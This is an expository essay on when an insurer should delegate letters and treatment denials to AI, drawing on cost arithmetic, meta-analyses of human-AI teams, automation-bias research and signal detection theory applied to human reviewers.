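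The insurer also can't use any of these figures as its own error rate. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that the company's hallucination figure for the model had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Writing a letter with the patient's record at hand is also a different task from answering test questions, so the insurer has to count errors in its own letters.

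### A rule for delegating

With its own figures, the insurer can compare two ways of doing a task. If the AI does the work and a person checks it, the insurer pays for the AI, for the check and for the errors that get past it. If a person does the work alone, the insurer pays for that person's time and mistakes. Checked AI work is worthwhile when:

AI cost + verification cost + AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss < human cost + human error rate × loss

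Verification effort is the time and skill needed to check whether an output is right. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer detects, and the loss is the harm from one error that gets through. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, give all effort and losses in minutes of work.

| | Routine letter | Denial of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI cost | 0 | 0 |
| Verification cost | 5 | 10 |
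| AI error rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Loss from an error | 200 | 5,000 |
| Human cost | 20 | 20 |
| Human error rate | 2% | 1% |
| **Total, checked AI work** | **8** | **130** |
| **Total, human work** | **24** | **70** |

For the letter, the left side is 0 + 5 + 0.03 × 0.5 × 200 = 8, and the right side is 20 + 0.02 × 200 = 24, so the insurer should delegate it. For the denial, the left side is 10 + 0.03 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 130, and the right side is 20 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 70, so a person should decide it. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in denials because a wrong denial often depends on a document that isn't in the file, and because they have already seen the suggestion.

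Letters and denials differ in their error rates as well as in the size of the loss. After checking, 1.5% of the AI's letters are still wrong, against 2% of a person's. The AI route is also quicker, so delegating letters is better however large the loss from an error is. For denials, 2.4% of the AI's decisions are still wrong after checking, against 1% of a person's, so delegation is better only if the loss is small enough for the saved time to outweigh the extra errors. The limit is about 714 minutes, which is the 10 minutes saved divided by the 1.4-percentage-point difference in error rates. The loss from a wrongful denial is seven times that. Delegating denials would break even if reviewers caught 60% of the errors instead of 20%, or if the AI's error rate before checking fell to 1.5%.

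The rule compares checked AI work with human work, but the insurer could also skip the check. An unchecked letter loses an average of 0.03 × 200 = 6 minutes, less than the 8 minutes for a checked one. Checking takes 5 minutes and prevents only 3 minutes of loss on average, so on these figures the insurer should read a sample of its letters and send the rest unchecked. Checking is worthwhile only when AI error rate × catch rate × loss exceeds the time spent checking. Checking a denial is worthwhile because it takes 10 minutes and saves an average of 30, though having a person work alone would be better still.

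A denial can also be split, with a person deciding the request and the AI writing the letter. Writing the letter is then an ordinary drafting task, with costs more like those in the first column. Experiments on how people and AI divide work are a better guide to whether such splits succeed than arithmetic with invented numbers.

### What the rule leaves out

Measuring losses in minutes doesn't show who bears them. Of the 5,000 minutes lost to a wrongful denial, the insurer may bear a few hundred in appeals and complaints, while the patient bears the rest in pain and lost treatment. If the insurer counts only its own loss, at 500 minutes, checked AI work comes to 22 minutes, compared with 25 for a person, so under the rule it should delegate denials.

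Averages also don't show how errors cluster. Thirty wrong letters in a thousand might come from thirty unrelated mistakes, or from one misread clause that affects every patient with the same rare disease. If each wrong letter does the same harm, the expected loss is the same, but the repeated error is worse for those patients and possibly easier to detect.

The calculation leaves out the errors reviewers sometimes introduce by "correcting" outputs that were right, and the time spent redoing outputs they reject. Redoing rejected work adds well under a minute per case at a 3% error rate, but at a 40% error rate it could determine the conclusion.

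The rule applies to each task without accounting for reviewers' limited time. The insurer's five reviewers have 2,100 minutes a day between them. Deciding all 100 daily denials at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 of those minutes, leaving 100 for the 900 approvals.

Dekker and Woods's objection applies here too. The rule assumes that the figures for human performance stay the same after the insurer delegates the work. A reviewer who no longer decides requests from scratch may take 30 minutes instead of 20 when asked to do it again, make more mistakes, and catch fewer of the AI's. The comparison would then favour the AI partly because the AI had been doing the work. Some decisions also need an accountable person, however many minutes delegation would save.

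### What people actually hand over

Anthropic's study of its own staff is a useful comparison because the participants divided work every day without a formula. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude, though they used it for about 60%.

Most of their criteria correspond to a term in the rule. They delegated work that was easy to verify, where, as one put it, "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also delegated throwaway code, for which the loss is small, and self-contained pieces of a project. One didn't use Claude for tasks of under ten minutes, because explaining the task takes time too. The AI cost in the rule is therefore rarely zero for one-off work, though it is nearly zero for the insurer's thousandth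 letter.

They disagreed about whether to give Claude unfamiliar work. Some did so if the task was simple, while others used Claude only where they could judge the result. The rule explains both habits, since inexperienced people need more effort and make more errors when they do the work themselves, but also catch fewer of Claude's errors. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

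Staff also delegated work because it was boring, though boredom is not part of the rule. They said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of the work they did with Claude, and estimated that 27% of all the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. For that 27%, checked AI output should be judged by the value of having the work rather than not having it.

Respondents kept high-level design and matters of "taste" for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". In the company's usage records, design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of coding tasks between February and August 2025, and the average longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The survey has weaknesses because answers were not anonymous, enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and the company sells the product. It also predates several generations of models.

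Newer studies, most of them also based on Anthropic's data, suggest that people now hand over more important work but still steer it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions up to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. The kind of output also matters. Anthropic's June Economic Index (2026) found that building a website leaves much more to Claude's judgement than translating a document does.

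Earlier research had suggested that people kept consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, for themselves. Early results from a Stanford University group, which Anthropic published in August 2026, point to a shift. The group studied Claude conversations from April and May and found people delegating such tasks in over half of them. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted the output instead of using it word for word. Claude classified the conversations, and nobody could read them to check its work, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

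People can also adapt a text without verifying it. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's Peter McCrory says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, and that the value of a quick research overview depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. Besides chat users, businesses connect their own software to Claude, and in January 2026 Anthropic reported that automated use dominated that traffic.

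The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstates the poll it describes in its headline. By its own breakdown of about 9,700 users, 33% thought AI could do between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% thought it could do 60% to 90%, and about 4% thought it could do their whole job. So about half thought AI could do at least 30% of their tasks. Thinking AI can do a task is also different from being willing to send out its work unread.

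The Stanford group found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Someone who asks about an eviction notice may struggle to catch a wrong answer, and could lose their home because of it. Under the rule, they normally shouldn't delegate the question. But someone who can't afford a lawyer would otherwise face the landlord with no advice, so a fallible answer may still be the better choice.

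## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

Unlike someone who can't afford a lawyer, the insurer doesn't have to rely on AI. It can have a clinician decide, have the AI system decide, or have one check the other. The two together may do better than the clinician alone but still worse than the AI alone.

### Augmentation, synergy and Hedges' g

Let H be the average performance of people working alone, A that of the AI alone and C that of the combination, on a scale where higher is better. Then:

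- augmentation means C > H
- synergy means C > max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the larger of the two

Suppose clinicians decide 80% of requests correctly, the AI 90%, and clinicians using the AI 85%. This is augmentation but not synergy. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the AI makes clinicians more accurate, although the insurer would make fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as correct diagnoses, essay grades or minutes. Hedges' g puts them on one scale:

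g = J × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups, and J is a correction that matters only in small samples. If letters written with AI average 75 points, letters written without it average 70, and s is 10, then g is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average letter written with AI would be better than about 69% of those written without it. A negative g means group 1 did worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't reflect how important the outcome is.

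### What 420 papers show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 they had gone through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. (An effect size is one comparison, and an experiment can contain several.)

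On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which is called augmentation. There was no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The negative figure is based on much less evidence than the positive one. Most researchers never tested the AI by itself, so the negative figure comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, compared with 451 experiments for the positive figure. Those 54 experiments may be unusual. Eight were outliers, and without them the loss shrinks to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

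The results also varied widely. An estimated 93% or so of the variation for augmentation, and about 94% for synergy, reflected real differences between experiments instead of chance (a measure called I²). An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular office.

Combinations did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that the insurer's clinician should decide a request and the AI should write the letter. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and researchers who divide a task may choose one that is easy to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments before anyone treats division of labour as the cause of the better results.

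Because agents did the review, a paper they wrongly discarded at the start would never reach the later stages. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an agent built on a different company's model repeat a sample of the decisions. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. These checks are more reassuring about the numbers than about missed studies, and the two models could make the same mistakes. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

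### When the weaker judge has the last word

The pattern is older than generative AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with earlier kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

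In the 2024 data, combining people and AI helped when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments showed both results with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

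People could make the AI's answers less accurate without being careless. A hotel review is either real or fake, so when the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in about seven disagreements out of ten, and a person would have to choose the right side more often than that to improve on the AI's accuracy. A combined accuracy of 69% would mean that people chose correctly in about six disagreements out of ten, which is better than chance but worse than always accepting the AI's answer.

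Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves, but the experiments were not set up to test this.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove an exact condition for synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They assume that when the two agree, the final decision is the answer they agree on. Synergy then occurs if and only if, in disagreements, the person is right more than half the time when the decision follows the person, and the AI is right more than half the time when it follows the AI. They apply this to seven clinical datasets in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

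| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three rows, where doctors were at least slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, in all four studies where doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone, doctors lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In the knee study, for example, doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis and then saw a correct one from the AI kept their own 238 times and switched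 46 times. They gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The AI in those four studies was simulated, though, and doctors might respond differently to a product they have used for months.

### Better models, the same final grade

If people hold back a strong AI, improving the model should raise its score when it works alone but barely raise the score of people working with it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. The study randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or none. The tasks, which included revising a financial report and evaluating suppliers' contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Each task paid $15, or $30 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

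For tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had the models work alone, and experts graded the results by the same standard. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged 4.34. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and the best averaged above 6. But people working with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. They did better than the weakest models did alone, which scored 3.3 to 3.7, but worse than the strongest.

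The flat line is less certain than it looks. Critics noted that the averages for individual models are widely scattered, that the chart has no error bars, and that removing either of two extreme points might change the result. Merali replied that the calculation gives more weight to models with more submissions and adjusts for task difficulty, which nobody can do by eye. The p-value of about 0.85 means that the data fit a flat line well, but they might also fit a gentle rise. Even with a gentle rise, people using the best models would score well below what those models scored alone.

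Nobody knows why it happened. Participants may have edited good drafts into worse ones. They may never have seen a good draft, because they might have asked the model about only part of the task, whereas the models working alone received all of it. Or they may have accepted weaker work to finish sooner, since the basic fee was the same however long they took. This last explanation is consistent with the time per task falling by about 8% with each year of model progress. Comparing the submissions with the drafts in participants' chats would help separate these explanations. An employer would respond to the first by discouraging edits, to the second by teaching people to write better instructions, and to the third by changing how it pays.

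*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar gap in a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### Why the errors have to differ

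Combining two judgements can help only where they differ. Suppose the clinician and the AI each decide 80 out of 100 difficult requests correctly. If they make the same mistakes on the other 20, nothing prompts anyone to look at those requests again.

| Their mistakes | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Right after a coin toss | Right if someone settles 3 in 4 disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
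| Unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 | 80 | 88 |
| Partly shared (correlation 0.5) | 72 | 16 | 12 | 80 | 84 |
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

If their mistakes are unrelated, the person and the AI are both right in 64 cases and disagree in 32. Settling three-quarters of the disagreements correctly adds 24, for a total of 88 right decisions. The gain halves when the mistakes partly overlap and vanishes when they are identical. The mistakes don't have to be completely independent, but the combination can't fix those that both make. As the coin toss shows, disagreement helps only if someone has a reason to prefer one answer, such as a document that the AI never saw.

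Medical diagnosis is the best example of people and AI doing better together than either does alone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors, five language models and mixed groups. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the data covered more than 2,100 written cases and 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the individual doctors, but adding doctors still helped because they often knew the answer when the AI failed.

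Two differences may explain why the weaker side helped here but not with hotel reviews. First, nobody had to decide whom to trust. The groups were simulations that combined separate diagnoses, so no doctor could override a model's correct answer. Second, the questions were open-ended. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, two independent wrong answers seldom match, so agreement is a good sign that the answer is right. A hotel review has only two possible verdicts, so any two wrong answers match. The advantage was clearest for open-ended questions. It is not yet known whether it holds with real patients, whose symptoms haven't already been summarized in writing.

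Adding more people helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared mistakes eliminated about two-thirds of the possible gain. People who had AI help during the task made errors that were less alike, contrary to the worry that people using the same tool will make the same mistakes.

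Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, try to calculate how correlated a person's and an AI's errors can be before combining their answers stops helping. They argue that above a critical correlation, no rule that combines the answers using each side's confidence can beat the better of the two, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases in which both are guessing. In their tests on image labelling, pairs below the limit gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be chance.

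An employer shouldn't use Guo and colleagues' number for the limit, however, because their formula is exact only when both sides are right about half the time. For two sides that are 80% accurate, they put the limit at a correlation of 0.8, but their formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. The limit also doesn't apply to discussion, in which two people may arrive at an answer that neither had before. The advice to look for reviewers who bring different information still holds. A clinician who phones the hospital is more useful to the insurer than one who rereads the five documents the AI selected.

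### Consultants who kept control

Whether AI helps can depend on details that people don't notice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants and GPT-4, then the strongest model available. On 18 product-development tasks chosen to suit the AI, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. But consultants with AI did worse than those without it on a separate task, which asked which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet that seemed sufficient and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who had AI and 60% of those who had both AI and training in writing instructions for it.

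*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 consultants, apparently the AI users from that same brand task, did the work.

- "Centaurs" (14%) did the analysis themselves and used the AI for specific jobs, such as finding a formula or polishing their text.
- "Cyborgs" (60%) went back and forth with the AI throughout.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed it nearly everything. According to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of them changed nothing in its output.

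Centaurs, who used the AI only for selected parts of the task, recommended the right brand most often. Some cyborgs, who worked with the AI throughout, asked it to check its own work and were persuaded by its confident defence of a wrong answer. This is an extreme case of a checker sharing the errors of the work it checks, because the same model did both.

This is weaker support for keeping control than it seems. Nobody assigned the consultants to a style, so the best analysts may have preferred to do their own analysis. Only about 34 people were centaurs, and Candelon and colleagues compare them with other AI users, not with the consultants who had no AI and did very well. Keeping control went with fewer mistakes on a task that GPT-4 handled badly, but the experiment doesn't show synergy. A stronger model might also have read the interview notes correctly.

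### "The AI scores higher alone, so remove the person"

Merali's results and the negative average in both meta-analyses support this conclusion only if the score measures what the organisation wants, the test resembles the work, and someone would still notice the AI's failures once the person was gone.

In the brand task, graders who didn't know the right answer rated the memos written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, including the memos that were wrong. An employer who judged by persuasiveness would therefore have favoured AI on the task where it misled people.

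Accuracy also counts all errors equally, even when some do more harm than others, as with the urgent requests. Suppose the insurer's reviewers turn 40 of the AI's denials into approvals in a month. Clinicians then decide the cases again without knowing either answer, and they agree with the reviewers in 15 and with the AI in 25. The reviewers have added ten errors overall, so there is no synergy by Campagner and colleagues' condition. But if a wrongful denial again does 5,000 minutes of harm and a wrongful approval 1,000, the reviewers prevented 75,000 minutes of harm and caused 25,000, which leaves patients better off even though the insurer's decisions are less accurate.

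It is harder to judge how well a test matches the work, because tests can overstate or understate AI's ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why test scores overstate what AI does in practice. Models may have seen the questions during training, developers often grade their own products, and a model that succeeds half the time is far from ready to work unsupervised. Merali's tasks were also short and self-contained, whereas an insurer's file may be missing the document needed to decide the case. But much of the evidence that AI needs a person comes from badly outdated models such as GPT-4. The insurer can settle the question by running the AI on real requests for a few weeks without acting on its output, while clinicians decide the same requests without seeing it.

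The premise that failures will be noticed is weakest for denials. A wrongful approval produces a bill that somebody in accounts will see, but a wrongful denial can go unnoticed if the patient doesn't appeal. A second AI system could catch some of these errors if it doesn't make the same ones; otherwise a person has to check for them.

That person needn't approve every case, though. If the AI does better in the insurer's own trial, the insurer could check only a weekly sample of the decisions that are easy to reverse. A weekly check may find an error only after the patient has received the wrong letter, so for denials of urgent treatment the insurer would also need a way to catch errors before they harm patients. The law may require a person to decide, regardless of the trial's results.

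## Judging an AI's output independently

Checking an insurer's denials protects patients only if the reviewer would object to a wrong one, whether they check every denial or only a weekly sample. Suppose the AI system suggests denying a hip operation because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, which the policy requires first. To evaluate that suggestion, the reviewer looks for physiotherapy in the patient's record and rejects the denial if the record shows it. A reviewer who would have approved the denial whatever the record showed hasn't evaluated it, even if the denial is correct.

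People can easily mistake agreement with an AI for an independent evaluation of its output. When an insurer's AI recommends "deny" and a clinician agrees, the insurer's records show two matching verdicts whether the clinician read the file separately or just went along with the AI.

Proofreading catches errors in the text, such as a misspelt name or a missing paragraph, but a proofreader can still approve a letter in which an insurer refuses to pay for an operation that the policy covers. Reviewers used to be able to treat clumsy writing as some sign that the author hadn't thought hard, but AI drafts are usually fluent whether or not they are right.

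Trust is what the reviewer expects of the system before opening the letter. It may be well founded, since 970 of the insurer's 1,000 letters a day are right, but it can't help anyone find the 30 that are wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | The AI's output is right | The AI's output is wrong |
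|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Such under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance. At the insurer, it might lead a reviewer to change a correct approval to a denial.

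A reviewer can have a high rate of appropriate reliance without evaluating the AI's output. One who approves all 1,000 letters unread, 970 of them correct, relies on the AI appropriately 97% of the time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define appropriate reliance more strictly. The person must first have their own view, then either drop a wrong view for correct advice or keep a right one against incorrect advice. A reviewer who approves letters unread has no initial view, so none of those approvals count as appropriate reliance.

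Nobody can tell which column of the table a case belongs in when the decision is made because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, anyone who already knew the right answer wouldn't need the AI's. The table is therefore a tool for auditing past decisions. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that outsiders use the track record of a person and an AI working together as evidence. A patient who can't check one denial could still reasonably ask how often the insurer's process has been right in similar cases.

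### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion despite other evidence, for example by approving a suggested denial of hip treatment when the physiotherapist's letter on the screen supports the treatment. An error of omission occurs when nobody checks a case because the software didn't flag it, as when an urgent request sits in the ordinary queue. Training reviewers to question suggestions may reduce errors of commission, but it doesn't help them notice requests the software failed to flag.

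Over-reliance can have other causes. A reviewer may accept a wrong denial because their attention has faded after two hundred letters, or because they lack the expertise to see the mistake.

A clinician who often overrides an AI isn't necessarily judging its output independently. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to the law for healthcare facilities, warns of confirmation bias as well as automation bias. Clinicians with confirmation bias favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their own first assessment and dismiss it when it doesn't. Even if they override the AI often, they are relying on that first assessment rather than on the evidence.

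### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. For a reviewer, it needs two figures: the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then:

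- ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- reluctance to object: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. A reviewer with a d′ of zero objects to right and wrong letters equally often. A lower c means the reviewer objects more readily.

Suppose three reviewers each read the same 1,000 letters, of which 30 are wrong.

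| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Wrong letters caught | Right letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 25 | 485 |
| Ben | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 155 |
| Chloe | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 21 | 68 |

Ana has the best catch rate because she objects more, but she is no better than Ben at telling right letters from wrong ones. Chloe is as reluctant to object as Ben but much better at knowing when to.

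If a manager tells Ben to be more suspicious, he may end up with Ana's figures. He would catch 10 more errors but also reject 330 more sound letters, which would take 6,600 minutes to redo at 20 minutes each. For routine letters, where each missed error loses 200 minutes, catching 10 more saves only 2,000 minutes, so the change isn't worth it. For denials, where each missed error loses 5,000 minutes, it saves 50,000 and is clearly worth it. In both cases it would be better if Ben could tell sound letters from faulty ones as well as Chloe does, but telling him to be careful won't achieve that. He would need something like better documents, more time or training.

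The formulas assume that evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong letters, which is only approximately true of real cases. They also require many wrong letters. Each of the insurer's five reviewers sees about six wrong letters a day, so measuring a catch rate reliably takes weeks unless the insurer plants known errors.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, is a randomised trial of what happens when an AI gets worse while people are using it. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about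 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

The physicians seem to have made both kinds of reliance error. At the start they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some correct advice. By the end the AI was always wrong, and they gave a wrong answer in about 42% of cases.

But in that last stage their answers could be right only if they differed from the AI's, so they disagreed with the AI in at least 58% of cases. Most still didn't report that the AI had deteriorated. People can apparently reject a system's answers one after another without concluding that the system is broken. Someone who looked at the whole series of decisions would easily have seen the deterioration, and Neely notes that the researchers recommend that organisations do this kind of monitoring.

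The trial tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. In the last stage the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display, so some of the errors may reflect confusing material rather than deference to the AI. Neely adds that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A gradual decline would probably be harder to notice, so it isn't obvious that the abrupt failure exaggerated the result.

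### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If an AI's suggestions sway reviewers, it seems sensible to have reviewers commit to an answer before seeing them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. In one version, participants made a decision, saw the AI's answer and could then change their mind. In others, they had to wait for the AI's answer or click to see it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. However, people like such designs less and some of the designs take longer, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024).

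The heart-sound trial is evidence against the idea that people do better if they form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Doing so did not improve physicians' performance. In the final stage, those who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Both findings could be correct. An early answer helps if it contains information that the AI lacks, but with mismatched sound and pictures, a physician's first answer may have been close to a guess. When that guess was wrong, the AI may have given the same wrong answer, which the physician would have taken as confirmation. This explanation is speculative, and with only 48 physicians divided between groups, part of the 13-point gap may be chance. Even so, the trial makes it hard to recommend deciding first as a general solution.

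Even if recording a first answer doesn't improve the final one, it would let the insurer count how often reviewers drop a correct view for a wrong suggestion, and how often they drop a wrong view for a correct one. The trial also isn't evidence against the clinician's weekly sample, because that clinician never sees the AI's suggestions and so can't defer to them.

### Written rationales and other explanations

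A field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School and other universities suggests that explanations written by a language model can increase automation bias, even though explanations are supposed to reveal where the AI went wrong. The paper *The EU AI Act* recommends "explainability dashboards" for healthcare facilities partly to reduce this bias.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global competition for social ventures run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, AI assistance raised agreement with the AI by 19%.

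Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the research. Evaluators who saw a rationale followed the AI more than those who saw only its recommendation, especially when it advised rejection. They also rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should have passed. The researchers' explanation is that rationales replaced "independent verification" with persuasive text, so evaluators made fewer useful overrides.

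How much harm this did is less clear. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but in the 2026 version only the group without rationales did. The increase in deference is therefore better established than the claim that rationales wipe out the benefit of AI. The expert panel's opinion is also an imperfect standard, since nobody will find out how the rejected ventures would have done. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), another paper on the experiment, contains some evidence in favour of rationales. When the AI advised rejecting an entry on objective criteria, evaluators who engaged more deeply with the advice overrode it more often, especially if they had a rationale to read.

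Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in deference in a laboratory study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a few facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

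Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and in an exploratory analysis the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. In signal detection terms, the explanations made people less ready to object without making them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

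The participants had nothing to check an explanation against, though, because they and the AI saw the same short list of facts. They could treat a claim that long study hours predict a pass only as an argument. An explanation might help more if it pointed a reviewer to a particular page of a patient's record. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that results may depend on the task, and cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations did improve decisions. *Contrastive Explanations* suggests making explanations more useful by predicting the answer a person is likely to give and explaining why the AI's answer differs. It found that this can improve people's own decision-making skills.

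*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from the Harvard experiment that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold the AI's rationales. It also proposes having the AI make the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it. At the insurer, the system would attach a paragraph arguing for approval to every request it recommends denying. This seems better for denials than giving no rationale, because it gives the reviewer something specific to look for in the file. But it could also bias reviewers towards approval, persuading them to approve treatment that the policy excludes.

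### Displayed uncertainty

A confidence figure can help a reviewer decide which cases to examine. Suppose the insurer's system marks 50 letters as 60% certain and the other 950 as 99% certain, and both figures are accurate. About 20 of the 50 letters will be wrong, as will 9 or 10 of the 950. A reviewer could find about two-thirds of the day's errors by reading a twentieth of the letters.

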